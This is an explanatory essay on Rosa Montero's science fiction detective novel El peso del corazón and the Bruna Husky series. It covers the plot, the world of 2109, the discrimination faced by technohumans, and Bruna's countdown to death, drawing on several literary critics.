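# Rosa Montero's El peso del corazón and the android detective Bruna Husky

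## Who is Bruna Husky, and what happens in El peso del corazón?

*El peso del corazón* (in English, *Weight of the Heart*) is a science fiction detective novel by the Spanish writer Rosa Montero. It is the second of four novels about Bruna Husky, a private detective in the Madrid of 2109. Bruna is an android whose makers designed her for combat and brought her to life as an adult. She knows the date when a cancer will kill her, about ten years after she was brought to life, and counts down to it.

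Montero, born in Madrid in 1951, trained as a journalist and psychologist and has written about twenty books for adults and children, according to Barcelona City Council's profile, *Rosa Montero*. She has written for the newspaper *El País* since 1976. She came to science fiction late, and Sanz (2017), in *Human and Nonhuman Intersections in Rosa Montero's Bruna Husky Novels*, credits her popularity with making the genre much more visible in Spain. Bruna predates the books. Martín Rodrigo, in *Interview with Rosa Montero*, says that Montero began working on the character in 2007 and that Bruna Husky was first the name of Montero's own avatar in Second Life, an online virtual world.

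The series opened in 2011 with *Lágrimas en la lluvia* (*Tears in Rain*), whose title comes from a speech in the film *Blade Runner*. In that book, Bruna investigates why androids are losing their minds, killing people and then killing themselves. Someone has given them doctored memories. Bruna's friend Yiannis, an elderly archivist, discovers that somebody is also falsifying the official historical record to turn humans against androids, and the same conspiracy is behind both the memories and the falsified records.

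*El peso del corazón* picks up six months later. Seix Barral published it on 17 February 2015, according to the book's press sheet, and Lilit Žekulin Thwaites's English translation came out in 2016. Montero followed it with *Los tiempos del odio* (2018), in which a great blackout brings armed gangs out onto the roads, and closed the series with *Animales difíciles* (2025), which takes place in 2111. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Montero, Rosa* still describes the series as a trilogy, although it now has four books.

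### What a technohuman is

The proper term for someone like Bruna is "technohuman", but characters also say "android" or "replicant", or "rep" for short, often with contempt. Bioengineers make each technohuman for a specific kind of work, and Leone (2021), in *Unorthodox Theories and Beings*, gives combat, mining and mathematical calculation as examples. Bruna, a combat rep, is bigger, faster and better coordinated than most people, and sees well in the dark. Technohumans look human apart from a few features, most obviously their catlike eyes with vertical pupils.

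Technohumans never have a childhood. They start life with the body and mind of a twenty-five-year-old and with memories of growing up composed by a professional memory writer, as Emilio Ramón García describes in his chapter of Kietrys, Marchante-Aragón and colleagues (2025), *Diversidad y pluralidad en el mundo hispánico*. A law of 2101 governs these memories. Every technohuman receives a different set, but each set includes a scene, known as the "dance of the ghosts", in which the child, at about fourteen, learns from her parents that she is a technohuman. The memories therefore reveal that they are false, but technohumans keep them because they give some comfort.

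Bruna's memories are unusual because they come from a real person's life. Her memory writer, Nopal, gave her his own childhood, including the murder of his father, and she resents him for it.

For the first two years after activation, technohumans must do the work they were designed for, which in Bruna's case was soldiering. They are then free, with civil rights they won after a revolt in the 2060s. Roughly ten years after activation, they all die of Total Techno Tumor (TTT), a cancer that spreads through the body and has no cure. Konstantinova (2017), in *Posthumanism in Rosa Montero's Lágrimas en la lluvia*, reports a rumour in the novels that doctors could treat TTT if the government spent more on research.

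### The world of 2109

A single state, the United States of the Earth (EUT), governs the planet. The nations formed it for defence in 2098, after humans had met three extraterrestrial civilisations and lived through the Robotic Wars of 2079 to 2090. Those wars grew largely out of a race to seize distant planets by teleportation. The climate has collapsed. Sanz notes that the sea has risen by two metres and covers 18% of the Earth's former land surface. Water is so expensive that people wash in vapour. The French reviewer Jean-Luc Rivera adds that jellyfish have filled the overheated, emptied seas and are now the available source of protein.

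The plot also depends on the price of clean air. In the first novel, private companies own clean air and charge people to breathe it, until the Constitutional Tribunal rules this illegal. By the start of *El peso del corazón*, six months later, the clean regions, or Green Zones, have imposed a residence tax that the poor cannot pay, so the result is much the same. People without money end up in Zone Zero, the most polluted regions, and may not leave without authorisation. Professionals who go there to work earn double pay and stay for a year at most, to protect their health. Some families enter the clean regions illegally to protect their children's lungs. Others call them "moths" because they come towards the light.

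Above all this, two artificial territories orbit the Earth, and both bar technohumans. One, Cosmos, is a totalitarian state devoted to high technology. The other is Labari, where much of this novel's intrigue lies. A religious cult founded it during the Robotic Wars, on a structure of semi-artificial bacteria, as a perfect society for humans only. It has castes, false sunrises and sunsets, and a hatred of homosexuals, and its women count for even less than reps do on Earth. (The blurb for the English edition, which the catalogue TREHLUS21 reproduces, moves the sect to a distant planet. Labari is much closer than that.)

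### From the border to the bargain

The novel begins with Bruna queuing at the border to go home after finishing a case in Zone Zero. *Trans-species Collaborations in Response to Social, Economic, and Environmental Violence* (Leone, 2017) gives the fullest account of what follows. A transparent wall closes a mountain pass between the two zones. Its builders used clear material to make it less noticeable, but it has yellowed, as if with urine. While Bruna waits, hundreds of men, women and children rush the wall. The electric field throws most of them back, but a few get across. When Bruna sees a guard trying to throw a small girl back to the polluted side, she steps in and takes legal responsibility for the child.

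Bruna acts on impulse and soon regrets it. The girl, Gabi Orlov, is a ten-year-old orphan from Dzerzhinsk in Russia who trusts nobody and ties up her few treasured possessions with knots. Bruna thinks of her as a monster. Gabi bites Bruna's arm, and the wound becomes infected.

The bite sends both of them to hospital, where the staff check Gabi for the usual diseases of Zone Zero. They find scars from a rape and discover that she has absorbed high doses of radiation over a long time, which should be impossible because governments gave up nuclear fission power in 2059 after disasters in France and Russia. The damage will end in leukaemia. Leone gives Gabi five to ten years, while Ramón García, in Kietrys and colleagues, gives her under five because she has no medical insurance. On the shorter estimate, she has about as long to live as Bruna, who makes the comparison herself. The hospital reports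 the case to the ministry responsible for energy, as the rules require, but someone erases the report.

Treatment exists, but as an orphan Gabi gets no public health care, and Bruna's insurance does not cover a child who is not her relative. A member of the government offers to pay for Gabi's treatment if Bruna will investigate a case for him, and she agrees for that reason alone. Rivera describes the girl as a means of pressure that politicians and industrialists use against the detective, which seems fair, since Bruna could hardly refuse the offer.

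Leone identifies her employer as the Minister of Industry, Sustainable Development and Energy, and says he is also the man behind the crime. Konstantinova mentions only "the government official" who asks for the mission, so the identification rests on Leone's more detailed summary. Leone also suggests why a guilty man might want a detective. Two of his middlemen had begun to do business on their own, and he was losing control of the trade.

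### Labari and the hidden war

The case takes Bruna to Labari, where she goes undercover because its rulers would never knowingly admit an android. There, in one of the book's sharper arguments, a loyalist tells her that a society which openly admits its discrimination is better than a democracy which practises it and denies it. Bruna answers that the EUT's citizens can at least criticise an injustice and fight it. She has just watched the border police at work and does not defend the EUT's record, and this modesty makes her defence of democracy more convincing.

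The trail then leads to a war in the far north, where nationalist and religious groups are fighting the EUT out of the public's sight. War has "supposedly" been eradicated in this future, as Seix Barral's synopsis puts it. Combat reps do their compulsory service there without conviction. In a city destroyed by bombing, Bruna finds orphans, maimed adults and starving dogs. A black-market dealer pays children more than their goods are worth, and says he does it out of pity. A woman who has turned her flat into a home for children turns out to be an engineer who once worked at a place named Onkalo.

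The book's secret is Onkalo, a nuclear waste site in an uninhabitable part of western Finland. When the nations gave up nuclear energy, their governments agreed to bury the world's radioactive waste there in cylinders and then remove every sign of the site, so that no one would ever dig there out of greed or curiosity. Satellite navigation does not show it, and the few references in the Central Archive, the state-controlled successor to the web, describe Onkalo as a hell-like place from Finnish legend. But because thieves had stolen atomic material during the Robotic Wars and terrorist groups were growing stronger, the authorities moved the waste in a hurry. The engineers put off sealing the entrance so that they could keep testing radiation levels, which left a way in.

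Someone with power could therefore sell the waste stored inside. In Leone's account, the minister has been supplying it to Labari, which runs on nuclear energy, and to extremist groups in the far north and far south of the Earth. Labari's government is also trying to seize the store itself. The smugglers handle the waste carelessly and contaminate the places it passes through, including Dzerzhinsk, and this contamination has poisoned Gabi.

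Montero borrowed both places from the present. Dzerzhinsk is a Russian city of almost 245,000 people that made chemical weapons in the Soviet period, and Leone cites an estimate that 300,000 tons of chemical waste were dumped in and around it between 1930 and 1998. The pollution Leone describes there is chemical, and Montero added the radioactivity. The real Onkalo is an underground repository for nuclear waste on the Finnish island of Olkiluoto. When Leone wrote in 2017, its engineers planned to seal it eventually, leave it unmarked and let nature grow over it. The fictional governments follow nearly the same plan, and their secrecy helps the thieves because hardly anybody knows there is a site to guard. The engineer in the bombed city explains the danger to Bruna: "You can't see radiation or feel it or smell it."

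### Onkalo and the return to Madrid

Bruna goes to Onkalo with Clara Husky, a technohuman of the same model whose existence she has only recently discovered. They cross a wet, silent forest of blackened trees, without birds or wind. At the entrance, a female killer attacks them. Bruna loses an arm in the fight, and Clara dies killing the attacker and saving Bruna's life.

Paul Lizard, the police inspector who is by turns Bruna's rival and her lover, saves her from bleeding to death. He had tricked her into carrying a tracking device, and he follows its signal into the contaminated site and brings her out. Critics disagree about this rescue. Leone sees it as a return to the old pattern of a strong man looking after a woman, and points to Bruna's own wariness of depending on him. Konstantinova grants that Bruna leans on Lizard while she recovers, and even pretends to be sicker than she is to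 keep his attention, but sees the couple as partners who have got past such roles. Bruna's pretence supports both readings, because it shows her depending on Lizard and also allowing herself an affection she had refused for most of the book.

Back in Madrid, Bruna reveals the existence of the nuclear store and receives a prize for it. Yiannis uses the prize money to found One More Step, a political movement for social and environmental justice. He also adopts Gabi, decades after losing his young son. Bruna had told everyone, including Gabi, not to expect much from her, but by now the girl has made her a ring of knotted string.

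They came together largely through a story that Bruna has been inventing for Gabi in instalments. In a world without memory, every giant carries a dwarf on his shoulders, and each pair is perfectly happy. Then one dwarf wants to remember the good moments and starts drawing them on his skin. The past begins to look better than the present, and death enters the world and takes his giant. In the ending Bruna finally gives the story, the dwarf tricks death into drowning in a river of blood he has painted, and gets the giant back.

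Nobody can do the same for Bruna, and she is still due to die on a fixed date when the novel ends. She had three years, ten months and eleven days left when she learned how ill Gabi was. On the last page she has three years, eight months and thirty days, so the events since the hospital have taken about six weeks. She telephones her friend Mirari, a violinist, promises to leave her the bionic arm that has replaced the one Bruna lost, and is surprised at how little a happy heart weighs.

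## If technohumans have equal rights, why are they still treated as inferior?

Technohumans won legal equality in two stages, thirty-six years apart. In the first novel, *Lágrimas en la lluvia*, Montero (2011) gives the history as an encyclopaedia entry that Yiannis is editing for the Central Archive. In 2053 the Brazilian company Vitae used stem cells to grow an organism that was almost identical to a human being and could withstand the conditions in mining colonies on Mars and two of Saturn's moons. Vitae sold it as the Homolab, but people soon called it a "replicant", after an old film. By 2057 there were four lines of android, for mining, calculation, combat and pleasure, though the pleasure line later became illegal. Yiannis's entry describes them all as slave workers without rights.

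The revolt began in 2060 among android miners on the moon Enceladus. A platoon of combat replicants sent to put them down joined them instead and killed every human in the colony, and the rebellion spread into a war that lasted sixteen months. The androids were far outnumbered, though stronger and cleverer than the average human. Replicants then lived only about five years, so one human faction wanted to make no concessions and fight on until the enemy died out. That plan failed because the rebels had seized several production lines and were making more androids. Other humans thought that the rebels were right and campaigned for talks, and their opponents called them *chuparreps*, roughly "rep-suckers". Gabriel Morlay, an android philosopher who had taken over the leadership in 2061, negotiated a peace, the Moon Pact of February 2062, but his own short lifespan ended a few days before he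 could sign it.

In Yiannis's entry, the Moon Pact grants the rebels only "a series of rights", and androids gain more over the following decades, with riots in Dublin, Chicago and Nairobi between human supremacists and opponents of segregation. They get the same rights as humans only in the Constitution of 2098, the first of the United States of the Earth (EUT), so Leone puts equality too early in writing that the peace accords gave technohumans full civil rights. The constitution also introduces the word "technohuman", because "replicant" had become an insult.

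Sanz, however, holds that technohumans still lack the same rights as humans on Earth. She points to the ban on androids entering the orbiting territories, Cosmos and Labari, and to the degrading treatment androids sometimes receive. Neither settles the legal question, because the EUT does not make the laws of Cosmos or Labari, and degrading treatment can occur even where it is illegal.

Yiannis's entry offers better support for Sanz. It describes special regulations that apply only to technohumans. One forbids anyone to alter their implanted memories. Another requires them to work after activation for the company that made them, to repay the high cost of gestation. Technohumans do hold half the seats on the committee that decides how many androids to make each year and of what kind, and they run the production plants jointly with humans. But the equality of 2098 has exceptions, and both human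 supremacists and the Radical Replicant Movement, an android rights group, are challenging the rules in court.

### How inequality survives the law

The opening of the first novel shows how the Constitution works in practice. An android neighbour who has come to believe she is human tries to strangle Bruna, then tears out her own eye. Bruna calls the emergency service, which asks for an insurance number and hangs up when she cannot find one. She then calls the Samaritans, a charity for the uninsured, and the man who answers asks whether the victim is human or technohuman. Bruna tells him that he knows the question is unconstitutional, then realises that her answer has revealed that the victim is a technohuman.

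Everyone knows that the Samaritans put humans first, although it is illegal. The scene is painful because Bruna, though furious, can see the sense in it. If a service cannot treat everybody, perhaps it should save a human with fifty years ahead of her before a technohuman who may have only months. Technohumans already have short lives, and this reasoning uses that to justify giving them less care.

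In *El peso del corazón*, a border guard strikes Bruna, tells her that reps who cannot control themselves will have to be "exterminated like mad dogs", and has an offence put on her record. She has the same constitutional rights as he does, but he can decide what goes on her record.

Sanz uses this scene as evidence of speciesism, a term from debates about animals for treating a being as worth less because of its species. In the first novel, a drunk in Bruna's favourite bar promises to exterminate the reps like rats. Sanz observes that people in this world still use animal insults even though most of the animals have died out. The mad dog comparison returns later, when Bruna notices the nurses handling Gabi as warily as they would a rabid animal. Sanz separates the two uses because the guard is proposing extermination, while Bruna is describing something closer to a disease that calls for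 care. That distinction is fair, but Gabi is human, so belonging to the favoured species does not protect a poor child from being compared to an animal.

Other slights break no law. Bruna attends a human funeral and finds no other reps inside the crematorium. Through the door she sees twenty combat technohumans, the private bodyguards of the powerful guests, waiting outside so that the sight of them does not spoil the ceremony. She thinks of them as well-trained dogs. They have finished their compulsory service and are free to take other work, but they still do much the same job as before.

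Technohumans do not get a ceremony like that one when they die. Konstantinova describes the giant crematoria, called *moyanos*, that burn their bodies and sell the metal parts to people who need artificial limbs. Bruna visits one and hears the clinking screws of an android who had died alone and whom nobody cried for. This gives more weight to the novel's last page, where Bruna promises her bionic arm to her friend Mirari. Somebody would probably have reused the arm anyway, but Bruna chooses who gets it.

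The charge about medical research is harder to judge. Konstantinova goes beyond the rumour about a possible treatment for Total Techno Tumor (TTT) and alleges a policy, saying that the EUT sees no need to pay for research into a disease that humans do not get. Yiannis's entry attributes the ten-year limit to the state of technology and does not mention money. But it shows that the limit rose from about five years during the war to about ten in 2109, so more research might well extend it again. None of this proves that the government is letting technohumans die to save money, but they have good reason to suspect it, since the Samaritans put them last.

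Rivera says that the Human Supremacist Party carefully exploits an everyday racism that legal equality has not ended. Konstantinova recounts that in the first novel, the party's leader calls reps monsters that humans created, and some radicals want internment camps for them and an immediate end to their production.

Some people also make a more respectable case for stopping production. According to Yiannis's entry, they argue that because it was immoral to create replicants as slaves, no more should be made. Technohumans call this genocide. Morlay answered that technohumans are a new species and, like all living things, want to go on living. They depend on the plants for the next generation, and because they live ten years, almost all of them would be gone a decade after the last plant closed. The proposal can sound humane, presumably because it would harm no technohuman already alive.

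Some people who oppose violence against the reps still want them gone. Pardo-Fernández (2017), in *Los límites de la otredad en Lágrimas en la lluvia*, quotes a character who doesn't want anyone to lynch the reps but wonders why they can't go off and build a floating world of their own. He also discusses a scene in which Bruna senses that a hotel is about to tell her it is full. She imagines an Earth where reps can't enter hotels or ride the same trams as humans, then remembers that discrimination between species is still illegal. Pardo-Fernández compares her position with segregation in the United States and apartheid in South Africa, and argues that the scene shows inclusive laws are too weak to change what people believe. This is true, but Bruna fears a world without those laws, which still protect her from formal segregation even though they don't make the hotel welcome her.

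### Species and money

Both emergency calls in the first novel turn out badly. The charity discriminates by species, while the official service asks only whether the patient has paid and would have hung up on an uninsured human just as quickly.

Montero develops this second kind of exclusion much further in *El peso del corazón*. The border wall throws back humans who cannot afford the tax on clean air, while Bruna, an android with authorisation, can go home. Gabi, a human, has no right to treatment for her radiation sickness. Leone also draws attention to Mirari, a violinist who worked in the government's mines on another planet to pay for a seventeenth-century violin. Teleportation dissolved the bones in one of her arms, and she has had to play with a poor artificial one because she cannot afford better. When Bruna loses an arm, her insurance pays for the best available, which would not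 happen in a strict hierarchy of species.

Bruna ranks the two injustices in the first novel, when she passes one of the "billboard people", humans who walk the streets for fifteen hours a day in company colours, wearing screens that play advertisements and cannot be turned off. Most shops and bars refuse to let them in. Jobs with the oil company Texaco-Repsol are still in demand, because it pays partly in breathable air. Bruna reflects that technohumans suffer discrimination, but that the greater discrimination is "that of the powerful against the wretched". On the same page, in a passage Leone quotes in her later essay, Bruna calls technohumans a secondary species and third-class citizens. She takes the treatment of her own kind seriously, but thinks that other people are treated worse.

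Poor humans and technohumans often do not recognise each other as allies. Pardo-Fernández points to the narrator's remark that fanaticism and speciesism feed on desperate people like the "moths", the poor who slip illegally into the clean zones. The supremacists can assure someone with no money and no clean air that they are still better than a rep.

Bruna is prejudiced too. *El peso del corazón* begins with her impatient thought that humans are slow, heavy elephants. Her worst moment comes in the first novel, when she wakes with a hangover beside Maio, an Omaá, one of the extraterrestrials who live on Earth as refugees. They are officially classed as "Other Beings", but the everyday word is *bicho*, which the English translation renders as "creep". Bruna uses the word and wants to vomit. Omaá refugees are stateless and the poorest of the aliens, which is why people despise them most, so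 here too contempt depends on wealth as well as species. Konstantinova finds it ironic that Bruna, who disgusts many humans, feels the same disgust herself. Her reaction is also believable, since she was shaped by memories of a human childhood.

Bruna does not much like other reps either. She avoids their company and cannot stand the Radical Replicant Movement, whose leader says she would rather be a rep than a human. Bruna regards this as wallowing in victimhood. Montero gives technohumans a grievance but does not suggest that it makes them better people.

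### The argument in Labari

Bruna's defence of democracy against the Labari loyalist depends on this record of broken promises. The loyalist prefers a state that admits its discrimination to a democracy that denies it. He is largely right about the denial, as the transparent border wall, the erased hospital report, the hidden war and the secret waste store show. Manufacturers also conceal that they make androids in identical series. Labari, by contrast, tells androids that they may not enter and women what rank they hold.

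But admitting an injustice does nothing to reduce it, and Labari is less candid than the loyalist suggests. Leone takes Labari's false sunrises and sunsets as a hint that its hierarchy is also man-made. Bruna replies that people in the EUT can at least criticise injustices and fight them. She can concede nearly everything the loyalist says about how the EUT behaves, because her claim is about what citizens can do in response.

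The history of her own species partly supports the reply. Between the Moon Pact and the Constitution, androids and their human allies turned a limited treaty into equal rights. But they had to fight a war to get the treaty, and they fought it as slaves with no citizenship to use. The record on clean air supports the reply less, since the residence tax soon undid the benefit of the court's ruling.

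Cuadra (2022), in *Prosopografía y etopeya en el personaje de Bruna Husky de Rosa Montero*, argues that technohumans in these novels are no longer slaves, only pariahs, and that the democracy Bruna defends is a trap that cannot be reformed. He draws on Mikael, a mathematician in *El peso del corazón* who has given up his university chair to live as a drug addict. Mikael finds the ultranationalists and religious extremists irrational, but he understands them because he shares their disenchantment with a world government so hypocritical, corrupt and remote from what people need. Cuadra says that there is no possible answer to this, and that Bruna falls back on the dogma that the system must be good because its official name is democracy.

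Yiannis calls the system disgusting himself, so his defence of it is not really dogmatic. He argues that it is the only democracy in the known universe, since the alien civilisations have aristocracies or dictatorships and Cosmos and Labari are totalitarian, and that it took humanity centuries of suffering to get even this far. One can object that Labari sets a very low standard and that the people at the border wall gain little from the comparison, but Mikael has nothing to offer them either. Cuadra also quotes a reviewer, Jordi Costa, who complained that Bruna thinks like a twentieth-century social democrat rather than an enigma of the twenty-second. Costa meant this as a criticism of the science fiction, but it describes her politics well and explains why she can despise the EUT's conduct and still prefer the EUT to Labari.

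### Friendship or politics

Equal rights have not made people treat technohumans as equals. Konstantinova argues that Montero calls for a change in how people accept themselves and treat others, rather than for political action, and that friendships across species break down the division between them.

Much of the plot supports her view. Bruna gets over her disgust at Maio by taking the alien in, and Maio later saves her life. Paul Lizard, the human police inspector who becomes Bruna's lover, lost his parents as a child, and a rep named Maitena raised him. Bruna calls Gabi a monster for half the book but ends up telling stories to her. No regulation brought about these changes, and it is hard to think of one that could have.

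Yet Bruna cares enough about Gabi to risk her life for her, and the girl's hospital treatment still depends on a corrupt official who can provide insurance. Friendship also could not abolish the residence tax or pay for research into TTT. Leone, who also values the care these characters give one another, observes that the marginalised are readier to overcome their prejudices than people in power. This is a serious problem for a purely personal remedy, because the people whose minds most need changing are the least likely to befriend a rep.

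Leone also concludes that the novels fall short of showing a broader movement for justice like Spain's 15M protests of 2011, since the engineer and the black-market dealer who help children in the bombed northern city each act alone. Her criticism fits the city well but the ending less so, because Yiannis's One More Step is a political movement, as Leone herself reports. The ending also weakens Konstantinova's claim that Montero prefers personal change to mobilisation, although the movement is founded so late that readers never see it achieve anything.

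The story connects the two remedies more closely than the criticism does. Bruna takes responsibility for one child at the border, and the investigation she accepts for that child's sake leads to Onkalo and, in turn, to the movement Yiannis founds. The android revolt began similarly, when soldiers on Enceladus sided with the miners they were supposed to crush. It won rights only after the rebels had taken over factories and found human allies to campaign for them. Bruna distrusts all political groups and is unlikely to lead one. Yiannis, her human friend, starts the movement, and its cause, social and environmental justice, includes the poor of Zone Zero, whose treatment she had judged the greater wrong.

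## What does knowing the date of her death do to Bruna?

Bruna has three years, ten months and twenty-one days to live when *El peso del corazón* begins, and three years, eight months and thirty days when it ends, so the story takes about seven weeks. According to Cuadra, the first novel opens at four years, three months and twenty-nine days, a little more than five months before the second. Bruna treats the countdown as running to the date of her death, but a tumour is unlikely to kill her on an exact day, and Cuadra takes the figure as the time left before she falls ill. Bruna repeats the count so often that Sanz calls it a kind of obsession.

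Counting down to her death makes Bruna impatient. In the border queue, she thinks of humans as elephants and of replicants as "fast and desperate tigers". Pardo-Fernández (2020), in *La replicante de Rosa Montero*, quotes her complaint about humans' very long lives and interminable old ages. An hour in a queue uses up the same share of Bruna's remaining life as ten hours would for a human with forty years left.

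Employers also count the years Bruna has left, and they value her life less because of it. Clients readily send reps into toxic places because the reps will die soon anyway. A disease that takes twenty years to develop cannot kill someone with four years to live, but Bruna has only four because of how her makers built her, and the clients treat that as a reason to put her at risk. The Samaritans reason in much the same way when they put humans first.

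The count also gives Bruna a reason to keep away from people. A human lover would outlive her, and another rep may die before she does, as did her first partner, Merlín, a well-read calculation rep. Sex with strangers carries less risk, and Pardo-Fernández quotes a passage from the first novel in which Bruna goes out at night looking for an encounter strong enough to defeat death.

Bruna's countdown to her death is a weaker reason for refusing Gabi, since the girl may not live much longer than she will. Gabi also trusts nobody, because her childhood taught her to expect harm long before anyone measured her radiation. Bruna remembers a terrible childhood too, so the countdown may explain less of her coldness than she thinks.

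### The tiger and the bear

On the first page, Bruna is a "tiger trapped in the tiny prison of her life". Seix Barral connects the image with a line by the writer Elias Canetti about a tiger that paces in front of the bars so as not to miss the one brief moment when it could be saved. Bruna's counting looks like the same kind of watchfulness, but nothing she does in this novel can change the date of her death.

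Bruna's other animal is Melba, a polar bear in a pavilion in Madrid. The wild polar bears drowned when the Arctic ice melted, some after swimming more than three hundred miles. A helicopter followed the last known bear, and Konstantinova stresses that the people on board filmed her death instead of rescuing her. The pavilion shows the footage. Bioengineers made a copy of her from stored genetic material, using a technique like the one that produces technohumans, and make another whenever the current bear dies. Leone adds that Melba will die of the same cancer as Bruna, after an even shorter life.

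Bruna often visits Melba, the bear, and can spot her in her tank when other people cannot. Sanz emphasises their solitude, since Bruna thinks of herself, like Melba, as the only one of her species. Leone emphasises that both are replaceable, and that the thought of an endless series of Melbas makes Bruna fear that her own life counts for less than a human's. Both descriptions fit Melba, since she is always alone but there is always another bear to succeed her.

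Konstantinova points out that Melba, the bear, can be content because she does not understand her situation, while Bruna understands hers perfectly. Like Bruna, Melba has a tumour and a short life, but she does not count down the days, so comparing them gives some idea of how much of Bruna's suffering comes from knowing when she will die.

### One childhood and twelve bodies

Bruna seems to differ from every other android because Pablo Nopal gave her memories of a real childhood. She thinks he made her a monster among monsters. An ordinary android can dismiss her past as fiction, but Bruna grieves for a man who really was murdered, even though he was never her father.

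Konstantinova compares Nopal to a parent passing on genes, and also to a brother, because he and Bruna remember the same parents. The comparison explains why Bruna keeps seeing Nopal even though she resents him. He chose to give her the painful memories, but he is also the only person who shares her past.

Then Bruna discovers that manufacturers secretly make androids in series of twelve to save money. Clara Husky comes next alphabetically in her series, so Bruna's first name probably just means "number two". Leone condemns the practice for putting production costs ahead of the dignity of the person produced.

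Sanz answers that Bruna's body is mass-produced but her memories are still unique. This is only partly right, because every technohuman has unique memories. Bruna's are different because they really happened, to Nopal. Eleven other women have the same body as Bruna, and she shares her childhood with him. Only the six years or so since her activation, and whatever she does next, belong to her alone. The countdown measures how much of that life she has left.

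### The giants and the dwarves

In the story Bruna invents for Gabi, memory and death both begin with a dwarf's drawings of happy moments. Before memory, there is no difference between male and female. Each pair is made up of a dwarf, who contributes intelligence, imagination and subtlety, and a giant, who contributes serenity, sensuality and courage.

The story makes more sense as an account of discovering death than as a literal claim that memory causes it, since creatures who cannot remember yesterday cannot miss anybody or count the days they have left. Melba lives more or less in that state, but Bruna doesn't return her characters to it. The dwarf defeats death with the same skill that caused the trouble, by making another picture. In Konstantinova's summary it is a river of blood, and in Cuadra's it is a sea that comes to life, with a boat in which the pair escape.

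Cuadra traces the story to Plato's *Symposium*, where Aristophanes describes the first humans as double beings whom the gods cut in half. He dislikes Bruna's version of the myth. He reads the dwarf as a physically weak woman who gets her way by being clever, and the giant as the strong, stupid man who carries her. He identifies them with Bruna and Paul Lizard, and regards the ending as an old romantic fantasy in which a woman expects love to overcome death.

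But the passage he quotes doesn't call the giant stupid, and the more obvious pair is Bruna, who is 1.90 metres tall, and Gabi, the ten-year-old she is talking to. If Bruna is the giant, death takes her and Gabi has to get her back. Konstantinova also treats the story as something between a mother and a daughter. Bruna may be using it to tell the child that she herself is going to die, and then adding an ending she cannot promise. Nopal gave Bruna a past without asking her, but Gabi can ask questions about the one Bruna invents for her out loud.

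Among other things, Bruna adds a three-headed dog "because monsters are beautiful". For much of the book she has called both Gabi and herself monsters.

### A sister and an arm

Clara saves Bruna's life at Onkalo and then says her last word, "Hermana" ("sister"). The manufacturer made the two women alike because it was cheaper, and Clara treats the likeness as a family tie.

Bruna finds it comforting afterwards to think of the other Huskys, "the D, the E, the F". She wonders whether humans feel something similar when they look at their children. Technohumans are sterile, so this may be as close as she can get, though the others are sisters rather than descendants and none of them will live longer than about ten years. Konstantinova finds it ironic that an assembly line makes Bruna feel closer to humanity. Her comfort is a complete change from the first novel, where a chain of identical bears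 filled her with dread. Since then she has met one of her copies, who died for her.

In the telephone call on the last page, Bruna tells Mirari that she will soon inherit the best bionic arm in the world, and gives her own countdown of three years, eight months and thirty days as the delivery date. Konstantinova says Mirari has been breaking the law to save up for a good arm, so for once the number is good news for somebody. Bruna seems to enjoy the rather grim joke.

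Konstantinova sees the gift as a kind of survival, because Mirari will be part android and something of Bruna will go on after her death. Konstantinova draws on the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who wants people to stop thinking of life as merely a path towards death. This survival is metaphorical, as Konstantinova acknowledges, and Bruna will not experience it. Leone argues, more simply and convincingly, that the promise gives Bruna a sense of purpose that outweighs her anguish about dying.

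Bruna's knowledge of when she will die also explains the title. Seix Barral calls the novel a metaphor for the weight of life and the darkness of death, and in the final sentence Bruna learns how little a happy heart weighs. She had avoided other people because she thought they would give her more to lose. By the end she does have more to lose, but she dreads death less.

The lightness does not last. Pardo-Fernández quotes a scene from *Los tiempos del odio*, five and a half months later by the count, in which Bruna drinks a glass of wine to settle her nausea. She suspects that manufacturers put a chip in androids to stop them from killing themselves and so protect an expensive product. The suspicion fits badly with the first novel, where androids with doctored memories do kill themselves. Bruna is horrified to think that humans have taken away what she considers a living being's greatest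 freedom, control over its own death. She already knows the latest date on which she can die, and now she fears that she may not be allowed to choose an earlier one.

### The argument about Lizard

Critics disagree most about Bruna's attachment to Paul Lizard. Leone is uneasy about his rescue of her at Onkalo, but also credits Montero with warning that a society built on care could still leave women depending on strong men. Konstantinova prefers the view of Fátima Serra-Renobales, who finds in the couple an ideology of inclusion and a new order in politics, society and love. Leone reports that Serra-Renobales also finds significance in their surnames, which are both names of animals. Serra-Renobales published her essay in 2012, three years before *El peso del corazón*, so it can support a view of how the couple began but not of the rescue.

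Cuadra is much harsher than Leone. He says Montero turns the detective story into a romance and gives a muscular, shaven-headed heroine the love life of a traditional woman. Lizard is taller than Bruna and twice as wide. He intercepts her calls, hides transmitters in her clothes and turns up to save her. Cuadra compares him to a stalker with good intentions. The tracking device does deserve that criticism, because Bruna hadn't agreed to carry it, even though it saved her life.

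These critics say little about the difference in the couple's life expectancy. Lizard is human and will probably outlive Bruna by decades. He has very likely already lost a rep he loved, because the one who brought him up must have died long ago. He knows the grief that comes with loving a technohuman, and he loves Bruna anyway. His choice supports Konstantinova's view of the couple better than the rescue does.

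In *Los tiempos del odio*, terrorists take Lizard hostage and Bruna dies rescuing him. Cuadra reads this as further proof of her submission and sees her as a female Christ who sacrifices herself for love. He had already read Lizard's rescues of Bruna as proof of her submission, so it is hard to see what either character could do that would count against his theory. A simpler explanation is that each is willing to take risks for the other.

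### A smaller body

In the fourth novel, Bruna gets round the ten-year limit that still applies to other technohumans. Eva Cosculluela, reviewing the book in Heraldo de Aragón's *El mundo de mañana* (2025), explains that a powerful poison had brought Bruna close to death and that someone has transplanted her memories into a new body. She had lived in the old one for almost seven years, and her counter has now gone back to zero.

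Cuadra says that a corporation rescues Bruna, and that she ends up on the side of the oppressors, with eternal life as her reward. In a second review, *La furia de vivir*, Cosculluela says that Yiannis devised the treatment, which makes the rescue look more like the act of a friend. "Eternal life" is also an exaggeration, because although Bruna might get another body after this one, Cosculluela reports that she still knows exactly which day she will die and finds it hard to accept.

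She has also lost her strength. Her new body is that of a calculation rep, the type Merlín was, and it is so small and light that she thinks she has gone from being a panther to being a squirrel. She is prodigiously intelligent and has a photographic memory, but she misses being able to react to an attack in half a second.

Cosculluela reads the change as an image of ageing, in which people gain experience and calm but watch and complain as their bodies fail. The reading is good, though slightly cruel for a technohuman. Konstantinova had noticed that androids would do anything to grow old, while humans in these novels pay surgeons to hide their age. Bruna gets the weakness of old age without the long life that normally comes before it. However, the comparison fails on timing, because ageing is gradual and brings death nearer, while Bruna changed all at once and gained years.

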